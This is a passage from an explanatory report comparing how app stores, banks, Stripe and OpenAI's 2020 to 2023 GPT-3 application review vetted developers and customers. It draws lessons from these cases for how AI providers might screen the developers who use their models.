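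Google originally planned for its Android developer verification rule to cover every app installed in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. The rule that took effect there on 30 September applies only to apps from Google Play and six stores run by phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi. Sideloaded apps are still exempt, so the rule does not yet cover the phone scam that Google used to justify it. Google will start extending the rule to every country in January 2027, beginning with the same seven stores and adding all other sources over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations.

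The remaining 1% includes people with good reasons not to register. The digital-rights group EFF gives the example of someone who makes a private-networking app for dissidents in a country where distributing it is dangerous. That developer would have to trust Google not to give their name to the government. EFF also argues that central control over apps invites governments to use it. This concern seems realistic, since Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 after government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia.

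F-Droid said Google's registration rule would end the project in its present form. It distributes apps by many independent volunteers and says it cannot make them register with Google. If it registered the apps itself, it would in effect take over the exclusive right to distribute other people's work. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, adds that malware authors can register too, and that Play Protect already scans apps for malware, regardless of who wrote them.

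Google has responded with two exemptions. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without government ID and share apps with a limited number of devices, which Google raised from 20 to 50 by November 2026. Experienced users can switch on an "advanced flow" that permits unregistered apps. According to Forsythe (2026), the user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day before confirming the change. The restart cuts off a scammer's call, and the wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone for help.

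The limited account suits a student sharing an app with classmates, but its fifty-device limit makes it of little use to someone making software for dissidents. That developer can stay anonymous only if each user completes the advanced flow, and the people who most need the app may not be comfortable with developer settings. Once the rule covers them, users who already have an unregistered app will have to complete the flow to update it, unless they connect the phone to a computer and use a developer tool. Some may skip the update and go without security fixes. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a reader poll in which 82% said the approach was overkill or made Android less open, though readers of an Android news site are probably keener on sideloading than most phone owners.

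Keep Android Open is right that a criminal can register. Google's case for the rule depends on how hard it is for that criminal to get another identity after a ban. If identities are easy to borrow or buy, the rule will mostly inconvenience honest developers. Google has reported how many apps have registered but not how much malware the rule has stopped. The most useful test will come in 2027, when the rule starts applying to sideloaded apps.

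### What review costs developers

An honest developer pays the fees, waits for documents and may have to resubmit an app several times. This is a modest burden for an established company, and Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes. The burden is heavier for a volunteer with no income from the app. Developers in countries under comprehensive US sanctions cannot comply at all, because Google cannot legally verify them. Google does not run the checks on devices inside those countries, but a developer there still cannot register an app for users elsewhere.

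Developers also face inconsistent decisions. Apple and Google removed dozens of small nudify apps in January 2026, but left X and its Grok app in both stores after weeks of reports that people were using Grok to undress women and children. By then X had promised to restrict the feature, which may explain the decision. Developers of smaller apps could reasonably ask whether Apple and Google would have given them as much time to fix theirs.

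Apple and Google sell their own apps and services, so they compete with some of the developers whose apps they review. They also take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps. In 2025 Apple rejected 283,820 submissions under its Business rules, which cover payments and subscriptions, nearly twice as many as under its Safety rules. Many of the Business rules protect customers, for instance from misleading subscriptions, but others protect Apple's commission. For example, Apple removed *Fortnite* in 2020 because its developer, Epic, had added its own payment option.

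Google's verification plan raises a similar concern. When Google announced the plan, it was fighting a court order that Epic had won in a separate case, which required Google to stop penalising developers who use rival app stores. EFF pointed out that registration would show Google which apps its rivals distribute and who makes them. Google replies that developers remain free to use any store. That is true, but they will need an account with Google to reach most of those stores' customers in the ordinary way. An AI provider that asks its customers to describe unreleased products would learn similar things about companies that may compete with it.

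### Why a model-based product is harder to review

App review works best when the reviewer and the public get the same software. A developer submits a file, the reviewer tests it, and users download it. If the developer changes the code, the new version normally goes back through review.

Developers can get around app review to some extent, because an app can load new material from a server or contain features that stay hidden until later. Epic added its payment option to *Fortnite* this way, submitting a version with the option switched off and turning it on remotely after Apple approved the version. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something ordinary, such as a calculator or a puzzle, and then changed to commit fraud.

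A developer building on a model API doesn't need hidden code to change what a product does. The bicycle shop can rewrite its bot's standing instructions on its own server in a minute, turning the same program into a tax adviser or a writer of phishing emails. Even with the same instructions, the product's behaviour depends on what people type into it, as it did with the nudify apps. The provider can also change that behaviour by updating the model.

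A pre-launch review of such a product therefore goes out of date much faster than a review of an ordinary app. Apple has to discover changes from outside, but an AI provider receives the standing instructions with every request, so it could compare them with the version it approved and review the product again if they differ.

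## How banks and payment processors check customers

Before the bicycle shop sells anything online, it needs a bank account and a way to take card payments. The bank judges the shop by its documents and later by its transactions because, unlike Apple, it has no finished product to test. Banks must check customers by law, and regulators can fine them heavily for failing to, whereas Facebook and Apple mostly wrote their own rules for developers.

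National laws mostly follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF (2012) issued the current set and has amended it repeatedly, most recently in 2025. The recommendations aim to keep criminals from moving money through the financial system, and they prescribe a process called customer due diligence.

### Customer due diligence, step by step

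The bank first identifies its customer. For the bicycle shop, it checks the company's registration, its address and the identity of whoever is opening the account against documents or databases the applicant does not control.

The bank then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. If a second company owns the shop, the bank has to identify the people who own or control that company. US banks must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one person who runs it. The EU uses a similar threshold, and from July 2027 a single EU regulation will replace much of its members' separate legislation. If the six people at the bicycle shop owned equal shares, each would own less than 25%, so a US bank would have to identify only one person who runs it.

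In February 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that handles financial crime, stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again every time it opened another account. Banks now have to identify owners only when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

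Congress also wanted companies to report their owners to a government database, but a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the companies that would have had to report. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies' searches of the database fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. US investigators therefore still depend heavily on what banks find out.

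Next, the bank assesses the customer's risk. FATF lets banks apply simpler checks to low-risk customers, like a local bicycle shop. A company owned by a foreign politician requires enhanced checks, such as evidence of where the owner's money came from and a senior manager's approval.

After opening the account, the bank monitors it. Suppose the shop said it expected $20,000 a month in sales, then received $400,000 from abroad and forwarded it the same day. The bank's software would probably flag the activity, and an employee might ask the shop to explain. If the explanation doesn't make sense, the bank sends the government a suspicious activity report (SAR). US banks generally have 30 days to file one after detecting the activity. They don't have to prove a crime, and they aren't allowed to tell the customer about the report. Filing a report doesn't automatically require the bank to close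 the account.

### How Stripe admits a merchant

Opening a business bank account can take days or weeks, but Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, can admit a merchant in minutes. The merchant enters a name, a tax number, a website, a description of the business and the bank account where Stripe should send the money. Stripe's software compares these details with other records and asks for documents if they don't match.

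Stripe requires some information from a merchant immediately and some later, often once the merchant's payments pass a certain total. A small shop may therefore start selling before Stripe asks for a photo of its owner's passport. If the owner misses a later deadline, Stripe can stop sending money to the shop or stop accepting its customers' cards.

Stripe can begin with a light check because it handles the money. It usually waits a week or two before a new merchant's first payout, and it can hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue to cover refunds. If a fraudster gets through sign-up, Stripe may still catch them before paying out anything.

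The card industry also tries to stop rejected merchants from moving to another processor. Mastercard runs a shared list called MATCH. Acquirers, the banks and processors that handle merchants' card payments, must search it before accepting a new merchant. An acquirer that drops a merchant for one of the listed reasons must add the business and its main owners to MATCH within five days. The entry stays there for five years.

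The reasons for listing a business include fraud and money laundering, but also insolvency, poor data security and too many chargebacks (payments that a customer's bank reverses after a dispute). The chargeback threshold is 1% of the number of sales in a month and $5,000 in total. If a bicycle shop makes 400 sales in a month and five customers dispute $1,000 bicycles, it meets both thresholds. An acquirer that then drops the shop must list it, even if a bad delivery company caused all the disputes.

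Many other acquirers will refuse a listed merchant, although the listing does not formally bar them from accepting it. Mastercard does not verify the entries, so a merchant who disputes an entry generally has to persuade the acquirer that made it.

### The shell-company experiment

Ownership rules work only if businesses follow them. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether businesses did so by trying to buy shell companies, which have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. In *Global Shell Games*, they reported sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for others, in 182 countries.

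The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Most asked what identity documents they would have to provide. The researchers randomly varied the other details:

- In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- To suggest corruption, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing.
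- To suggest terrorist financing, he came from a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- Other versions mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

Of the replies, 48% fell short of the international standard, including 22% that asked for no identification at all. The study applied the standard strictly, so a firm that asked only for an ordinary passport scan failed. About a quarter of the replies asked for the notarised or certified copy needed to pass, and the rest were refusals.

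The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. It was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and eight in rich countries. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of firms that replied asked for no identification. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in tax havens.

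Customers whose emails suggested corruption did not face stricter checks. Outside the US sample, firms asked for certified identification in response to 18.9% of the baseline emails and 15.2% of the emails suggesting corruption. The difference mostly reflects fewer replies, though Findley and colleagues treat it as a fall in compliance. Among firms that replied, about a third asked for certified documents in each case. This is still a poor result, because the riskier customer should have faced more checks. Firms were more careful about terrorism, offering an untraceable company in response to 5.4% of those emails, compared with 8.7% of the baseline ones.

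Telling firms about the rules made little difference, but mentioning the IRS, the US tax authority, cut the share of emails to US firms that produced an untraceable company from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms seem to respond to an authority they expect to hear from.

About half the emails in the international sample and three-quarters in the US sample got no answer. Some firms may have ignored the emails because the customer seemed suspicious, but this probably explains few of the missing replies. The researchers later asked firms that had ignored every email a harmless question, whether they were still in business, and over 90% ignored that too.

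A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although governments had spent the intervening decade tightening ownership rules. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) reported that 10% of approaches led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7%, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so these small changes may not mean much.

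One reason may be that some of the new rules required declarations but did not require anyone to check them. Britain's public register of company owners, for example, included an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in Heaven. Britain did not require company directors and owners to verify their identities until November 2025.

### The same test on banks

Banks face closer supervision than firms that sell shell companies, so they might be expected to check customers better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman registered real companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea and asked banks around the world for accounts. Their 2021 draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, reports that they made 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks and received replies to 3,532 of those approaches.

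Banks refused more often when a customer demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, a country the researchers had chosen to suggest terrorist financing. They generally either turned riskier customers away or applied roughly the same checks as usual, rather than asking for more proof of identity. They also paid little attention to the potential reward, as a company with $30 million in business did no better than one with $500,000.

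In the published study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) also found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. They suggest that bank employees follow routines instead of weighing each customer's risk. But an email exchange is only the start of an application, and some banks might have asked harder questions before opening an account.

### What the system costs and catches

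In the best-known criticism of money-laundering controls, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times as much as authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

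Pol warned that the data were too poor for a definitive finding. The $3 trillion is especially uncertain, since nobody can observe most criminal income. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* calls global figures of this kind "facts by repetition". The cost estimate is also uncertain because banks combine money-laundering checks with other compliance work, so it is difficult to say how much they would save without the money-laundering checks.

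Pol's comparison also leaves out deterrence. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, point out that a system that deterred all money laundering would seize nothing, while a bad one could seize large sums because there was so much to find. They still consider the existing system far from effective. Even the highest estimate they cite, from the European police agency Europol, is that only 1.1% of illegal activity is detected.

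Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) gives an example of costs to criminals that seizure figures miss. Dutch police records from 2003 to 2011 showed that drug traffickers paid 10–15% to smuggle cash to Colombia, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%. On a typical shipment of €300,000, that is at least €30,000 instead of €1,500. Being kept out of banks can therefore be expensive, but the records covered only six smuggling operations, all of which the police had caught, so they don't show how many traffickers still managed to use banks.

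US institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, according to Judge and Kashyap. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million in 2025. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of FinCEN's annual report, gives 4.8 million for the 2025 fiscal year.

IRS (2026) figures show that its criminal investigators searched reports from banks and other institutions in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In nearly 80% of investigations, a suspicious activity report was linked to a main subject, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that only 11.7% of IRS investigations began with such a report. The reports seem to help with existing cases more often than they lead to new ones.

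These percentages also count cases that used reports, so they don't show what share of reports were used. The IRS opens only a few thousand criminal investigations a year, so it could use reports in every one and still leave millions unused. US banks must file separate reports on cash transactions above $10,000, and GAO measured the use of these more directly. It found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small.

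*Assessing the value of objective suspicious transactions in Dutch anti-money laundering investigations* (2026) found that reports triggered by a fixed rule added 15,403 people and organisations to a network built from other suspicious transactions. Of these, 83, or about one in 186, were already under investigation. The reports may help an investigator find links in an existing case, but they would be a poor reason to close the accounts of all 15,403.

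The number of suspicious transaction reports is a bad measure of success. *Strategies to avoid blacklisting* argues that FATF encourages over-reporting by treating more reports as a sign that a country's businesses take money laundering seriously. Banks also have an incentive to over-report, since a regulator may punish them for missing a criminal but is unlikely to punish them for an unnecessary report.

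### When banks drop whole categories of customer

A small account may earn a bank very little, while one serious mistake can lead to a large fine. Investigating each risky customer also costs money, so closing every account in a category can be cheaper. This practice, called de-risking, is nearly the opposite of assessing each customer's risk.

Money-transfer firms and the migrants who use them have suffered when banks dropped the firms as customers. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 such firms in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, a major channel for sending money to Somalia, where many families depended on relatives abroad and there was hardly any formal banking. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, closed its Somali customers' accounts.

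Charities have similar trouble, especially if they work near wars. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits on these issues, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, but a delay can be serious when the money is for food or medicine.

Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way trade-off between catching illicit money, protecting civil liberties and giving people access to banking. They think the current system could improve on all three before it has to give up some of one for another. FATF changed its standards in 2025 to stress proportionate checks and to encourage countries to bring more people into the banking system, according to FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025). It is unclear whether this will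 make banks keep unprofitable customers.

Governments can also encourage account closures. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. The idea was reasonable, because fraudsters need a bank to charge people's accounts. In the first settlement, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million over allegations that it had ignored signs of fraud, including large numbers of returned payments.

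But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had previously published a list of merchant categories associated with high risk. The list included scams alongside lawful businesses such as payday lenders and sellers of firearms and pornography. Critics said the investigation and the list together pressured banks into dropping lawful customers. The agency withdrew the list in 2014, and the Department of Justice ended the investigation in 2017. There is still dispute over how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of the investigation.

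The argument returned under the name "debanking". In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to discourage banks from serving someone, and to look for past closures based on politics, religion or lawful business. The order said banks should decide on individual, objective assessments of risk. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said the nine largest national banks had restricted lawful industries, including coal, firearms and adult entertainment, or required extra approval for them.

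Requiring extra approval for riskier customers harms them much less than closing their accounts, and anti-money-laundering rules require banks to scrutinize these customers more closely. A bank can reasonably ask an online gun shop how it checks buyers, but it has a weaker case for refusing every gun shop without asking. Customers often can't tell whether a bank assessed them individually or rejected their whole industry, partly because the bank cannot mention a suspicious activity report when it explains a closure.

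### What AI providers can borrow

Stripe's approach suits a model API fairly well. A provider can let the bicycle shop start with a small spending limit and a basic check, then ask for documents as its use grows. But Stripe's losses tend to rise with the amount of money it processes, whereas one dangerous answer from a model may cost the customer only a few cents. A provider therefore needs to ask for more information when a customer wants a riskier capability, even if the customer spends almost nothing. It should also review its spending thresholds regularly, because a fixed dollar limit allows more use each time model prices fall. Inflation similarly extended the $10,000 rule to more ordinary transactions.

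A provider could cheaply test whether such tiers work by adapting the bank experiment. It could send itself applications, some ordinary and some with obvious warning signs, and see whether its staff ask different questions. Otherwise, a company with a detailed risk policy might not notice that its staff give every applicant the same checklist.

Providers could also share a list of customers they have banned, so that a fraudster could not move straight from one provider to the next. MATCH shows that such a list needs safeguards. A provider should record why it banned the customer, keep evidence and remove old entries, and someone other than that provider should hear appeals. Otherwise one company's mistake could shut a legitimate developer out of the whole market. US law also specifically allows financial institutions to share suspicions with each other. FinCEN (2025) counted over 6,100 institutions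 registered to do so and 48,223 suspicious activity reports that mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2024, only about 1% of all suspicious activity reports.

AI model providers have no general legal duty to check customers comparable to a bank's, although the US government has proposed requiring cloud-computing companies to check theirs. A provider that asks for more documents may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Banks face less of this risk because their domestic competitors must follow the same basic rules.

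Banks also report their suspicions to FinCEN, which can combine reports from institutions that each saw only part of a scheme. FinCEN (2026) describes the advisories and trend analyses it sends back. AI providers can call the police or warn one another, but no equivalent authority collects reports from all of them. If someone splits a harmful project among three providers, each may see only a few odd requests.

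Money is also easier to trace than a model's answer, which, like the data Kogan kept, can be copied without a record of who sent or received it. A bank transfer identifies the sender, recipient and amount, and a court can sometimes freeze the funds years later.

Finally, being refused by an AI provider may harm a customer less than being refused by a bank. The Dutch drug traffickers paid at least 10% to avoid the banks. A customer refused by an AI provider can try another provider or download a publicly released model, and the only drawback may be that the replacement is not as good.

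## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, developers could use GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, only through an API that OpenAI opened in June as its first commercial product. They needed OpenAI's approval twice, once to join and again before launching an app. Developers whom OpenAI turned away had few alternatives, because GPT-3 was the most powerful text generator on the market.

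OpenAI (2020) argued that an API was safer than publishing the model, because the company could change or withdraw access if a use turned out to be harmful. It had worried that its previous model, GPT-2, would be used for disinformation, which is difficult to prevent once anyone can download the model. OpenAI also chose an API because it would help pay for research, and because most small companies could not afford to run GPT-3 themselves.

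New developers joined a waiting list and could not experiment until OpenAI had reviewed them. Once admitted, they could build an app and show it to a few people. Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 guide for developers, explains that OpenAI considered an app live if it served more than five people, including the developer's colleagues. Anyone who passed that limit without approval could lose their API key without warning and might never get another.

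### What the reviewers wanted to know

OpenAI's production review covered five questions:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the app?
- How risky is it?
- What will the developer do about misuse?
- Who are the end users?

The second question was especially important because an open-ended app lets people produce large amounts of text on any subject with little effort. On a web page where anyone can type a request and get text back, for example, one visitor might ask for a wedding speech and the next for fifty fake product reviews. A reviewer can't tell from the app's design which use is more likely.

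A constrained app restricts what people can do with the model. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* shows how to build one, GPT Answers, which answers questions only from a file the developer supplies. OpenAI's guidelines classed such apps as "almost always approvable," but reviewers still decided each case separately.

Many apps fell somewhere between these two. A developer could constrain an app more by having a person check each answer, limiting who could log in, filtering the output, limiting how much people could type or keeping the app to one topic. OpenAI (2021) said in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* that it required developers to adopt such safety measures before launch, and that its staff also attacked some apps to look for weaknesses. More than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by then.

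### The pre-launch form

If the bicycle shop had built its customer-service bot on GPT-3, OpenAI would have asked for a contact name, a LinkedIn profile and a company website on its pre-launch form. These identity checks were light, since applicants could write "N/A" if they had no LinkedIn profile and "Personal Usage" if they had no company.

The shop then had to confirm that it had read OpenAI's guidelines, describe the bot in no more than five lines and say how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it needed to process. At the prices on the form, $100 bought nearly 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the more expensive of the two models listed. If each exchange with a customer used 500 tokens, $100 would pay for about 3,300 exchanges.

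OpenAI also wanted a video of the bot running, with up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. The shop might film one customer asking about brake pads and another asking for a racist joke, so the reviewer could see whether the bot refused, changed the subject or told the joke.

This test was sensible and easy to run, but the shop chose the inappropriate input and could keep filming until the bot gave an acceptable answer. GPT-3 could also give different answers to the same question, because developers usually had it pick each word partly at random. The reviewer saw only one of those answers and, unlike an app-store reviewer, couldn't try the app.

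The remaining questions covered the maximum length of customers' messages and the bot's replies, who the users would be, and the terms of any free trial. The shop also had to list its measures against misuse, such as limits on how often someone could use the bot, content filters, human review or a notice that an AI had written the text. OpenAI said it would typically respond within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

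### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a very open-ended text adventure game in which players type what their characters do and a model writes what happens next. The start-up Latitude released it in late 2019 and had over a million players within about two months, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. By early 2021 OpenAI was its only model provider.

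Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 essay that in the spring of 2021 he discovered a crisis involving a customer's text-based role-playing game, whose stories included sexual encounters with children. Both players and the model introduced this material. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd", which includes sexual stories about adults. The essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, does not name the customer.

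Latitude gives a slightly different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it noticed stories players had published and was the one to start the conversation with OpenAI. In both accounts, the evidence came from what players wrote after launch. A reviewer could have seen that the game was open-ended but could not have predicted what a million players would do with it.

Reviewers also had few written rules about what an app could generate. Adler said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020. It had rules only about kinds of use, such as a ban on illegal surveillance. A reviewer could therefore decide whether to allow a game, but had little guidance on what its stories could contain.

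OpenAI then prohibited sexual content involving children, and Latitude agreed with the decision. But Latitude says it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own and released it in April 2021. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica*, Latitude admitted that it had not warned players.

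The filter blocked many innocent stories. Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake. The company's moderators read private stories, which Latitude says OpenAI required. The game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

Some of the players Latitude banned had not written the offending text. Other players discovered that the stories Latitude had used to train its version of the model contained unsafe material. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but says OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data, and the game continued to produce unsafe scenes by itself. In a game where the player and the model take turns writing, the provider or developer has to check that the player wrote the offending text before banning the account.

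OpenAI's filter would probably have made many mistakes too. The company had set it to accept more false positives out of caution, and Adler later called the filter of that period "really, really inaccurate". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that Latitude eventually found an approach that reduced the over-blocking and let it keep using OpenAI's model. Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. It has since changed its main provider and no longer depends on just one.

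### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, used GPT-3 for about a year without OpenAI's approval. In 2020 he built Project December with a borrowed beta-testing credential. On the website, people could talk to a friendly chatbot called Samantha or create their own personality by writing a short description and one sample line. Users paid five dollars for about 160 replies from GPT-3.

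That autumn, a user created a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. A newspaper article about him in July 2021 made the site popular, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). OpenAI replied that it was concerned people could make racist or overtly sexual chatbots. Rohrer told the podcast CodeNewbie that the company wanted him to record users' conversations, monitor them and flag problems. He refused, and in September OpenAI began cutting off his access. The Samantha chatbot ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down.

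Rohrer considered the monitoring a gross violation of privacy. He argued that a conversation with a chatbot is the most private kind because no other person takes part. His users were consenting adults, and he found the idea that a chatbot could be dangerous laughable. He also complained that OpenAI's strict rules were blocking the most innovative uses of its model.

OpenAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, so its side is known mainly from its rules and from Rohrer's account of their discussions. He said OpenAI was worried that a depressed person might ask a chatbot whether to kill themselves and be told yes, or that someone might ask it how to vote. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, quotes the company's documentation on similar risks, including false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. To reduce these risks,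 OpenAI allowed only chatbots with a clear business purpose or value to the user. One developer in the thread had built a general-knowledge bot without a content filter, and when asked whether using a certain racist word was racist, the bot said it was not.

Rohrer's privacy objection was serious, and AI Dungeon's players had raised the same one a few months earlier. But OpenAI had said in 2020 that it would cut off apps with too few safeguards against misuse by their users. Project December let people create any character they liked, and Rohrer, its developer, refused to monitor their conversations with it.

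The concern about suicide also looks more reasonable now than it did to Rohrer. Adler's essay mentions a 14-year-old who killed himself after suggesting to a Character.ai chatbot that they could die together. The case involved a later system, and it doesn't show that recording Samantha's conversations would have protected anyone.

Project December also exposed a gap in the review, which covered only developers who asked for it. Rohrer said OpenAI hadn't noticed his site. It might have noticed sooner by looking for unapproved accounts whose traffic suggested a public product.

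### The misuse OpenAI had not prepared for

By March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It also found people generating spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common.

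As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk, and advertisements for fake cures also need only a paragraph.

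OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, so these findings don't establish that political disinformation was rare. Spam is repetitive and racist role-play tends to contain recognisable words, but a competent propagandist's requests may look like ordinary political writing.

It also did not say how many of the hundreds had used an app that had passed review. The pre-launch review would have missed a spammer who generated advertisements alone and never launched an app. Racist role-play can take place inside an approved game even if its developer answered every question honestly, so the review could have reduced it only by requiring better safeguards in the game.

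### From approval to monitoring

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, though they still needed approval to launch. OpenAI said better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Peter Welinder, who ran its products and partnerships, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) that the rate of misuse OpenAI had identified was "really, really low".

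OpenAI also updated its list of prohibited content, which ranged from hate speech to malware. It banned nearly all sexual content because its software could not reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material, but said it hoped to allow some of it later. The rule was blunt, but after AI Dungeon, developers at least knew what to expect before they built something.

OpenAI ended launch approval in autumn 2022, although most accounts date the change to March 2023. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that from 25 October 2022 developers could launch as soon as they had submitted their form. By then OpenAI asked only for a two-sentence description, a short video, and confirmation that developers followed the rules and attached a label for each end user to their requests. On 9 November 2022 the company stopped asking developers to register apps.

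On 1 March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the removal of pre-launch review (Gizmodo, 2023). The same day, OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT.

In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson gave two reasons: "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved", and OpenAI's monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. The company would now monitor apps' traffic to find problematic ones and investigate when necessary. When it ended registration in November, OpenAI had said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

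The spokesperson described the old system as a queue in which developers waited for approval of an "app idea in concept". The original form required more than a concept, since developers had to submit a video of a working product. But OpenAI was right that it could learn things from traffic that it couldn't learn from a form. Staff had learned about AI Dungeon's stories by looking at what players wrote.

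OpenAI had other reasons to make the change. It wanted more developers, and TechCrunch noted that automation would reduce its reviewers' work and let it accept more apps. It was also under pressure to earn money after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that if another company allowed some use without a safeguard, OpenAI's staff would reason that OpenAI would add little harm by allowing it too. He worried that every company could reason this way and keep loosening its rules.

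OpenAI also announced that day that it would keep API data for 30 days, and that some customers could ask for a shorter period. This was good for privacy but limited how far back an investigator could look.

### Why most apps passed

A high approval rate can have several causes, and only some of them would suggest that the review was a waste of time and support ending it. In each of these invented examples, OpenAI receives 1,000 applications and rejects 40, all of them for harmful apps.

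| Invented figures | Few bad applicants | Deterrence | Weak test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful apps that developers want to launch | 40 | 240 | 200 |
| Harmful apps whose developers decide not to apply | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Harmful apps submitted | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmful apps rejected | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful apps approved | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Harmful apps the review keeps out | 40 | 240 | 40 |

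OpenAI would see the same approval rate in all three cases. If there are few bad applicants, ending the review lets in 40 harmful apps, and whether that matters depends on how much damage they do. If the review works mostly through deterrence, ending it lets in 240, and OpenAI couldn't foresee this from the approval rate, which leaves out the 200 developers who stayed away. If the review is weak at detecting harmful apps, ending it lets in only 40 more, but 160 are already live and OpenAI should have been looking for them.

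Some evidence supports the first explanation. By March 2022, OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers and had stopped hundreds of bad actors, so the share it caught was probably around 1%. Welinder's comment about low misuse also fits. But both depend on what OpenAI identified, and some of the hundreds may have been end users rather than developers.

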